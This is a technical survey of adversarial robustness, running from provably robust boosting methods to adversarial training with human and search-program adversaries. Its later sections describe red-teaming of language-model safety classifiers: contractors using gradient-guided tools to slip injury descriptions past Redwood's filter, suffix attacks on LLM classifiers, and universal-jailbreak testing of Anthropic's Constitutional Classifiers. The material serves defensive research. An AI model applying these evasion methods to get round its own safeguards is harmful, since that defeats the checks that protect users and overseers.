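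Methods that give hard images less weight could lower robust accuracy on the weakest class if many of those images belong to it, even while the average rises. For example, if robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by eight points for cats and rose by two points for each of the other nine classes, the average would rise by one point.

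## Boosting methods built to resist perturbed inputs

AdaBoost can be made robust by counting a weak classifier's vote as correct only if it stays correct throughout the example's perturbation set. A large voting margin does not make it robust. Suppose that for every weighting of the training examples, some weak classifier is correct in this stricter sense on clearly more than half of the total weight. Then, by the min-max theorem, some weighted vote classifies every training example correctly under every permitted perturbation. It is hard to find such weak classifiers and to verify that they qualify.

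### Decision stumps and their exact worst case

A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and adds one of two values to the score. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to find the exact worst-case l-infinity change for a sum of stumps. Each stump depends on one feature, and the limit ε applies to each feature separately, so the adversary can find the worst change to each feature on its own and add up the effects. The score is constant between thresholds, so the adversary only needs to try one value in each interval within reach. With T stumps, this takes on the order of T log T steps per input.

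Suppose ε = 0.1 and an example with label +1 has the features (0.6, 0.5). There are three stumps:

- Stump A adds 1 if the first feature is at least 0.55 and subtracts 1 otherwise.
- Stump B adds 0.6 if the first feature is below 0.65 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise.
- Stump C adds 0.8 if the second feature is at least 0.3 and subtracts 0.8 otherwise.

The unaltered example scores 2.4. The adversary can move the first feature anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A and B together contribute −0.4 when that feature is below 0.55, 1.6 from 0.55 up to 0.65, and 0.4 from 0.65 upwards. The second feature cannot fall below 0.4, so C still contributes 0.8. The lowest possible score is therefore −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, so the example is provably robust.

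Training adds one stump at a time, choosing each to minimise the total loss at these worst-case scores. For a given feature and threshold, the loss is convex in the stump's two output values. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, the method takes the middle one, whereas nothing in ordinary AdaBoost favours that choice.

### A bound for decision trees

A decision tree can test several features in turn, so the problem can no longer be solved separately for each feature, and finding the exact worst case for a sum of trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst leaf an adversary can reach in each tree and add up these leaves' values. The sum is a lower bound on the true worst-case score, which may be higher because reaching the worst leaves in different trees may require incompatible changes. Treating the three stumps above separately gives −1 − 0.6 + 0.8 =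 −0.8, although no single change makes both A and B negative. For the robustly trained models, the resulting bound on the error rate was nearly always within half a percentage point of the exact rate.

With the exponential loss, this bound also gives a robust version of AdaBoost's weights. When the method fits the next tree, each example's weight is proportional to exp(−s), where s is the lower bound on its worst-case score. An example that the current vote classifies confidently can therefore still have a high weight if it lies close to the boundary.

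The next table gives the test error, in per cent, of boosted trees of depth 4 on unaltered inputs and on inputs with the worst permitted change. Features are scaled between 0 and 1.

| Data set | Limit ε | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, worst case | Adversarial training, worst case | Robust trees, unaltered | Robust trees, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
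| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 27.3 | 35.7 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 20.9 |

Adversarial training, which here used a random-search attack, helped less than the bound did on every data set. An attack can miss the worst change, which the bound always accounts for. The difference is visible in the trees' thresholds on MNIST, where more than 80% of pixels are either 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, an adversary can raise a 0 to 0.3 or lower a 1 to 0.7. The robust trees almost always split between those two values, so such a change cannot cross the threshold. The ordinary and adversarially trained trees often split very close to 0 or 1.

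Trees that test individual pixels are a poor fit for photographs, and Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, their trees had a certified robust accuracy of 25.3% and a clean accuracy of 41.5%. The best certified network in their 2019 comparison reached 32.0% and 49.5%.

### When the best answer lies outside the class

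Robustness on the training set does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. For ordinary accuracy, the classifier with the fewest training errors generalizes, given enough data, if it is chosen from a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this approach can fail for robust accuracy. They constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which no proper learner (one that must choose a member of the class) is guaranteed to succeed, however much data it has and even if some member is perfectly robust.

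A simplified version of their construction shows why. It has 300 inputs, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each choice of 100 inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single secret point in each of those inputs' perturbation sets and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a secret point, so at most one classifier outputs −1 at any given point. Therefore no two points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

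Suppose the data come from only 200 of the inputs. One classifier has all its secret points around the other 100 inputs, so it has no robust error on this data. A learner that draws 100 examples sees about 79 different inputs. It can avoid classifiers that fail near those, but it cannot tell which of the other 221 inputs are among the 200. If the 100 unused inputs were picked at random, the classifier it chooses will fail on average on about 55 of the 200, a robust error of 27%.

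A majority vote of any three classifiers in the class solves the problem, because no two of them are wrong at the same point and so the vote answers +1 everywhere. The vote is not a member of the class, because every member has secret points. Montasser and colleagues join infinitely many classes of this kind to defeat learners with any sample size.

They also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, some learner that may output a classifier outside the class achieves robust accuracy close to that of the best classifier in it. But the number of examples this learner needs can be exponential in the VC dimension. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022), Blum, Montasser and colleagues add that the result is not constructive and does not show how to use an existing non-robust learner.

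A related result does apply to existing learners that are already fairly robust. If a learner achieves a robust error of at most one third with probability at least two thirds, α-Boost, a standard boosting algorithm, can lower the robust error as far as desired. As in the opening argument, each classifier has to be robust on more than half of the data.

### Starting from robustness on a tenth of the data

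Blum and colleagues studied how to use a learner that is robust on only a small fraction β of the data. At the time, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 38% for ImageNet. When classifiers decide by majority vote and each is robust on only 10% of inputs, an adversary may be able to turn most of the votes against the correct answer on any given input. Blum and colleagues therefore replaced the vote with a sequence of classifiers that can abstain.

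Suppose an adversary can move a test input x by a distance of at most γ. The classifier receives z, which may be x or an altered version of it. A selective version of a classifier h returns a label only if h assigns that label to every input within γ of z, and otherwise it abstains. Since x is one of those inputs, any label it returns must equal h(x). The adversary can force the selective classifier to abstain, but cannot make it give a wrong answer unless h already misclassifies x.

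The selective classifier is certain to answer when x is perturbed only if h gives the same label everywhere within 2γ of x. Suppose inputs are numbers, γ = 1 and h changes its label at 0. The input 1.5 is robust in the usual sense, because a move of at most 1 cannot take it to 0. But an adversary can move it to 0.5, where both labels occur within a distance of 1, so the selective classifier abstains. The input 2.5 is safe because an adversary can move it no lower than 1.5, and every input within 1 of that has the same label.

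Blum and colleagues call a learner barely robust if, on any distribution of inputs for which a perfectly robust classifier exists, it returns a classifier that meets two conditions. The classifier must rarely be wrong on unaltered inputs, and for at least a fraction β of inputs, its prediction must stay the same everywhere within distance 2γ of the input. Their algorithm is called β-RoBoost.

1. Train a classifier on the data.
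2. Draw new examples and keep only those where an adversary can make every selective classifier so far abstain.
3. Train the next classifier on the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T classifiers.
5. To classify an input, go through the selective classifiers in order and use the first answer.

Each round handles at least a fraction β of what remains, so at most (1 − β)^T of the data is left after T rounds. If every classifier has a clean error of at most e on its own round's data, wrong answers add at most e/β. The robust error is therefore at most

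e/β + (1 − β)^T.

Running T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds with e = βε/2 is enough to reach a robust error of ε. With β = 10%, the share of the data not yet handled is at most 35% after 10 rounds, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30. The table gives the requirements for a robust error of 10%.

| Robust fraction β | Rounds | Clean error allowed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 300 | 0.05% |

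The later rounds require many draws to find examples that are still unhandled. For β = 10% and a target of 10%, the paper's bound on total data is about 1,200 times the amount required for a single run of the learner. Using β-RoBoost only to reach a robust error of one third, then switching to α-Boost, relaxes the limit on clean error to β/6, or 1.7% for β = 10%, whatever the final target.

### Why robustness within γ is not enough

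The condition requires robustness within 2γ, although the goal is only robustness within γ. Blum and colleagues proved that any learner that reaches the goal can be converted into one that meets the condition. With two classes, the conversion starts from a classifier h that is robust within γ on almost all inputs. The new classifier answers +1 within 2γ of every input that h robustly labels +1, and −1 everywhere else, so it is constant within 2γ of each of those inputs. It still labels the robust negative inputs correctly, since none of them can be within 2γ of a robust positive one. If one were, the adversary could move both to the same point, where h would have to give two labels.

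The same construction works with the labels swapped, and at least half of the robust inputs have one of the two labels in common. The construction therefore turns a learner with a robust error of 10% into one that is robust within twice the original distance on at least 45% of inputs, with a clean error of at most 20%.

A counterexample shows that the weaker condition can fail. It consists of infinitely many separate pairs of inputs, each with one input labelled +1 and the other −1. The adversary can move either input to a midpoint between them. Only one input from each pair ever occurs in the data, so a robust classifier must give the midpoint that input's label.

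A learner that labels every original input correctly and each midpoint at random, with equal odds, makes no clean errors. It is also robust on half of the data on average, without using any data. Yet no algorithm can guarantee a robust error below one half, because a finite sample of pairs gives no information about the other pairs. Boosting this learner would only combine random guesses. The stronger condition excludes it because the two inputs of a pair have different labels but can both be perturbed to the same midpoint, which puts each in the other's enlarged perturbation set.

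For neural networks, Blum and colleagues propose training one network to be robust within 2γ, then another on the training examples where the first fails, and so on. They did not test this method, and they note that it makes progress only if each new network is robust on some of the remaining examples. That condition is doubtful, given how badly networks did after adversarial training on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images.

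The other requirements are also hard to meet. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean error of 6.3%, well above the 1.7% allowed when β = 10%. A selective classifier also has to verify that the network's answer is constant around each test input, and a failed PGD attack does not prove that it is.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Training each new network on the previous network's failures does not ensure robustness, because the new network has its own weaknesses. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues combined two networks and picked one at random for each input. They trained the first with PGD and the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the pair on CIFAR-10 and reported a robust accuracy of 60.72% under the original attack and 37.37% under an adaptive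 one. A single adversarially trained network of the same design reached 45.08% under PGD.

The original attack averaged the two networks' raw scores, so a network with large scores could dominate the average. The adaptive attack averages their probabilities, which matches the defence more closely because the defence picks one network's answer regardless of how large its scores are.

In *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) require more of each network. For every pair of an example and a wrong label, a network loses a point if some permitted change to the input makes it predict that label, and gains a point if its answer is correct under all permitted changes. If a learner can produce networks whose average score is at least some fixed positive amount on every weighting of these pairs, some weighted vote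 of the networks is robust on the whole training set. With two classes, this again means that each network must be robust on more than half of the weight.

The practical algorithm adds one network at a time and trains it to lower the worst-case loss of the summed ensemble. To save time and memory, it evaluates the earlier networks only on the unaltered image while the attack searches for a change that fools the new network. It therefore does not train against the worst change for the ensemble.

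Abernethy and colleagues compared ensembles of five small residual networks with one 110-layer network trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, the large network had a robust accuracy of 46.0%, five 20-layer networks 45.6%, and five 32-layer networks 47.4%. Accuracy rises with the total number of layers (100, 110 and 160), so these results are weak evidence for boosting itself. The claim that boosting is faster is stronger, because the ensembles took only a fraction of the training time and were ahead at equal training times.

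### Voting on every altered input

Zhang and colleagues found that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose an input has three permitted changes and each of three classifiers fails on a different one. None of the classifiers is robust on this input, so they do not meet the condition of Abernethy and colleagues, but their majority vote is correct under every change. However the three changes are weighted, the classifier that fails on the change with the least weight is correct on at least two thirds of the total weight.

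MRBoost gives weights to individual altered inputs. In the AdaBoost game, this amounts to adding a row to the table for every permitted change to every example, and for each wrong label if there are more than two classes. Some vote is correct in every row if and only if, for every weighting of the rows, some classifier beats chance by a fixed amount. If the voting margin is positive in every row, no permitted change to a training example can change the decision, so positive voting margins guarantee input margins on the training set.

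MRBoost increases each training example's weight exponentially with the mistakes earlier classifiers made on it, trains the next classifier on the weighted examples, and finally gives all classifiers equal votes. Zhang and colleagues proved that the ensemble's smallest margin approaches the best possible value. Their bound on the shortfall grows with the number of input dimensions and shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the bound is too loose to be useful until the ensemble has many millions of classifiers.

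The version for neural networks leaves out much of the weighting. It samples training images uniformly and uses PGD to find one perturbation of each image that raises the loss of the whole ensemble, including the network being trained. It also adds a loss term that lowers the scores of wrong classes. The experiments therefore mostly test training against attacks on the ensemble, with no extra weight on hard images.

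The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation size of 8/255. The boosted ensembles consist of ResNet-18 networks, and each new network starts from the parameters of the previous one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly | 82.61 | 51.73 |
| One ResNet-152 network | 82.67 | 52.32 |
| Method of Abernethy and colleagues, five networks | 82.78 | 53.28 |
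| MRBoost, first network only | 81.34 | 51.92 |
| MRBoost, five networks | 86.16 | 54.42 |

The five-network models have about 56 million parameters and ResNet-152 has about 58 million, so they are roughly matched in size, though not necessarily in training computation. Going from one network to five raises MRBoost's robust accuracy by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by almost five. A comparison with an average of five separately trained networks would have shown how much of this gain comes from averaging alone.

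Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack only on single networks. Under that test, the added loss term raised the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network from 50.13% to 52.07%, so the term seems to improve robustness. With GAIRAT, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 58.99% to 61.79%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.04% to 44.22%. The ensemble's gain of 2.5 points under PGD is therefore uncertain until someone tests it with stronger attacks. MixedNUTS, a later combination of networks, did well on RobustBench, but it involves no boosting, so its results do not show whether the ensemble's gain would hold.

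## Adversarial training with people and search programs as adversaries

In the image experiments, the adversary could only make changes from a perturbation set. Text has no equally natural set, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Someone therefore has to read each altered text to decide its correct label. The adversary can be another person, a search program, or a person using software.

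Training against such an adversary usually follows a loop.

1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled data.
2. Have people or a program search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Have other people check the correct label of each one.
4. Add the checked examples to the training data and train again.
5. Search for failures of the new classifier, and repeat.

PGD constructs new examples for every batch, but a person may need many minutes to construct one. Researchers therefore retrain the classifier only a few times, on thousands of constructed examples instead of millions. Robust accuracy also has no exact meaning without a perturbation set, so researchers measure how often a classifier fails on a stored collection of constructed examples, or how long an adversary takes to find a new failure.

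### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this loop on a classifier that filters a language model's stories (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which the classifier rejects if it introduces a physical injury to any character. The task stands in for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic.

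The first classifier learned from 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Contractors labelled the snippets, and any they were unsure about counted as injurious. Ziegler and colleagues reweighted the data by repeating injurious snippets up to five times. This seemed to help in a preliminary test, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Three rounds of attack followed. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand, then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those that had worked, and finally contractors rewrote snippets with the help of software. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets, though not all of them were injurious. Each time, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so a larger training set can't explain any improvement.

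The software used the gradient to estimate which words most influenced the classifier's score, and highlighted them. It also suggested replacement words, ranked by how far they lowered the score. The contractor still had to make sure the text described an injury. The table gives the average number of minutes contractors needed to find one failure.

| Classifier | Without the software | With the software |
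|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases, although the figure of 44 minutes is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67). If contractors find failures at random, a doubling means that training removed about half of the failures they could find. Making failures a thousand times harder to find would take ten such doublings.

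Much of the filter's reliability came from its threshold. The classifier gives each snippet a score between 0 and 1, and Ziegler and colleagues rejected everything above about 0.002. This threshold rejected more than half of the sentences the language model proposed, but the model could generate replacements. Human raters found the filtered sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones, preferring them in about 49% of comparisons.

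On 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, the classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two afterwards. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets both times. Adversarial training did not visibly worsen performance on ordinary data, but the test was too small to show a benefit, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

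Two misses in 100,033 snippets is about one in 50,000. At ten seconds per label, finding one by random sampling would take about 140 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor using the software.

Other tests suggest that training fixed some failures without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, and the snippets that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions nearly as well. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

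Redwood Research later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and the project fell well short of that. One of the researchers needed only about 40 minutes to construct an example of a blatant injury that got past the classifier even at the strict threshold.

The classifier had also failed to learn its adversarial examples properly. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than 99% of the software-assisted rewrites in the validation set, most of which were injurious. Adversarial training must have raised their scores only slightly, enough to affect results at a threshold of 0.002 but not at 0.5. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. They recommended retraining more often and directing contractors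 towards the most blatant failures. The project used a classifier with only 304 million parameters and made several avoidable mistakes in its procedure, so it is weak evidence about what the loop could achieve at its best.

### Adversarial data collection for language tasks

Researchers also use the loop to collect training data for general language tasks. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and one of these three labels. The writers had to produce a sentence that fitted the label but that the current model misclassified, and at least two people had to agree on the label of each such sentence.

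The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third it was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on passages from Wikipedia, the only source in the first two rounds. Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round, which probably explains part of the initial drop.

The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy as each round is added to its training data. SNLI and MNLI are ordinary test sets. The test set for each of the three rounds contains only confirmed errors by the model that the writers faced in that round, and guessing would score 33%.

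| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| With round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| With all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Adding a round of data raised accuracy on that round's test by 15 to 25 points but did not help on the next round's test. This is partly by design, because writers in the second and third rounds looked for errors that remained after training on the earlier data. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets hardly changed.

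In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether trying to fool a model produces better training data than writing questions in the usual way. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All the groups used the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay.

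Training on adversarial questions improved accuracy on other adversarial questions. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time on a test set that earlier researchers had written to fool RoBERTa. The same model scored 12.8% when trained on ordinary questions.

BERT was significantly more accurate after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones when tested on nine of twelve data sets of ordinary questions from other sources, and the difference was more than ten points on six of them. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. Adversarial data often helped on DROP, but its creators had also written its questions to fool a model.

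Workers who try to fool a model tend to write the kinds of question it handles badly, which changes the mix of questions in the data. In comparable samples, questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 in the ordinary data to 159 among those that fooled BERT, and questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 to 50. Kaushik and colleagues also found that training on a random selection of everything the same workers had written typically produced better models than training on only the questions that fooled the model, even on adversarial tests. Training only on the hardest images also gave poor results in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

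A single round of data collection may be too short. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference examples over 20 rounds, using only ten passages. One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced about 7,000 checked examples. The test set was nearly 1,000 sentences that researchers wrote about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

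Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People averaged 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still found adversarial examples better value in the long run.

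The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the sentence, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the data from the third group. The benefit was smaller for a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% after training on the adversarial data and 83.1% after training on the ordinary data.

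On other passages, all the models had similar accuracy, including the one trained on none of the new data. The 20-round result is therefore compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' findings. Many rounds of adversarial collection can cover a narrow subject better than ordinary collection does, but neither experiment showed a general improvement on unfamiliar ordinary data.

### Nine rounds of retraining in Go

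In the board game Go, a search program can replace the human adversary, and the rules decide who has won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced programs trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They led KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of its own stones, which they captured. One of the paper's authors learned to win this way without a computer's help. The original adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateur players could beat that adversary.

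In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already started, was to include positions from known attacks in KataGo's training games. The second was to alternate between training an adversary against KataGo and retraining KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. The third was to train a new Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer.

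They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often these adversaries won. Visits measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, version of December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, version of May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
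| Nine rounds of retraining | Next adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Trained outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training these adversaries took less computation than training the programs they beat. The next adversary in the loop took 26% as much as the retrained KataGo, and the one from outside the loop took less than 5%. Retraining still made attacks harder, since the outside adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched more deeply.

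During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough search, but it did not learn a general defense against the ring attack. Each new adversary then found another version of the attack by changing the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to handle.

The attacks also took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work if researchers could find attacks with less computation.

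The win rates do not carry over to classifiers. A Go program chooses a sequence of moves, so an adversary has a whole game in which to steer it towards a position it misjudges, an opportunity that does not exist with a classifier that judges one input at a time. But KataGo's network has to predict whether a group of stones will survive, which is close to a classification task, and it failed on slight variations of positions it had trained on. A classifier trained to correct its known failures could likewise fail on slight variations of them. A fair test therefore needs a new adversary trained against the finished system, much like an adaptive attack on an image classifier.

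Go also has two advantages for adversarial training that text classification lacks. The outcome of a game leaves no doubt about the correct label, and the programs play far better than any human on average.

### Language models as classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether this kind of training is more effective on larger models. They turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a reply is harmless. Search programs added a short string to each input without changing its correct label, and the researchers measured the attack success rate.

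Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer constructed examples than smaller models to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example took more. Larger models were also often more robust to kinds of attack that they had not trained on.

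Howe and colleagues then plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, for a fixed attack success rate. A slope of 1 would mean that both have to increase their computation by the same factor. The slope was below 1 for all the models they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation for adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

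Larger models required more computation to attack at a given level of defence. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually require more computation than defending it. This prediction extrapolates beyond the models in the study and assumes that nobody invents a much more efficient attack.

Developers also use classifiers to stop language models from giving harmful answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests.

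Hours of testing can give a rough upper limit on how easy failures are to find. If testers find no failures in 3,000 hours, and their chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the true rate is at most about one failure per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to attackers who are about as skilled as the testers and use similar methods. A new approach can succeed where the old ones have stopped working, as the Go adversary trained outside the loop did.

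*Constitutional Classifiers* warns that training a safeguard classifier on poor attack examples may make it worse. It recommends checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, and leaving out supposedly harmless requests that are borderline. Without these steps, an automated search can produce many examples with doubtful labels.

Safeguards also have to keep false alarms rare, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A filter that wrongly rejected a quarter of harmless inputs, as Redwood's did, would block about 250,000 harmless requests. Redwood could accept that rate because its language model could simply generate another sentence, but a person with a harmless question would get no answer. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would block about 1,000 harmless requests, ten times the number of harmful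 ones.
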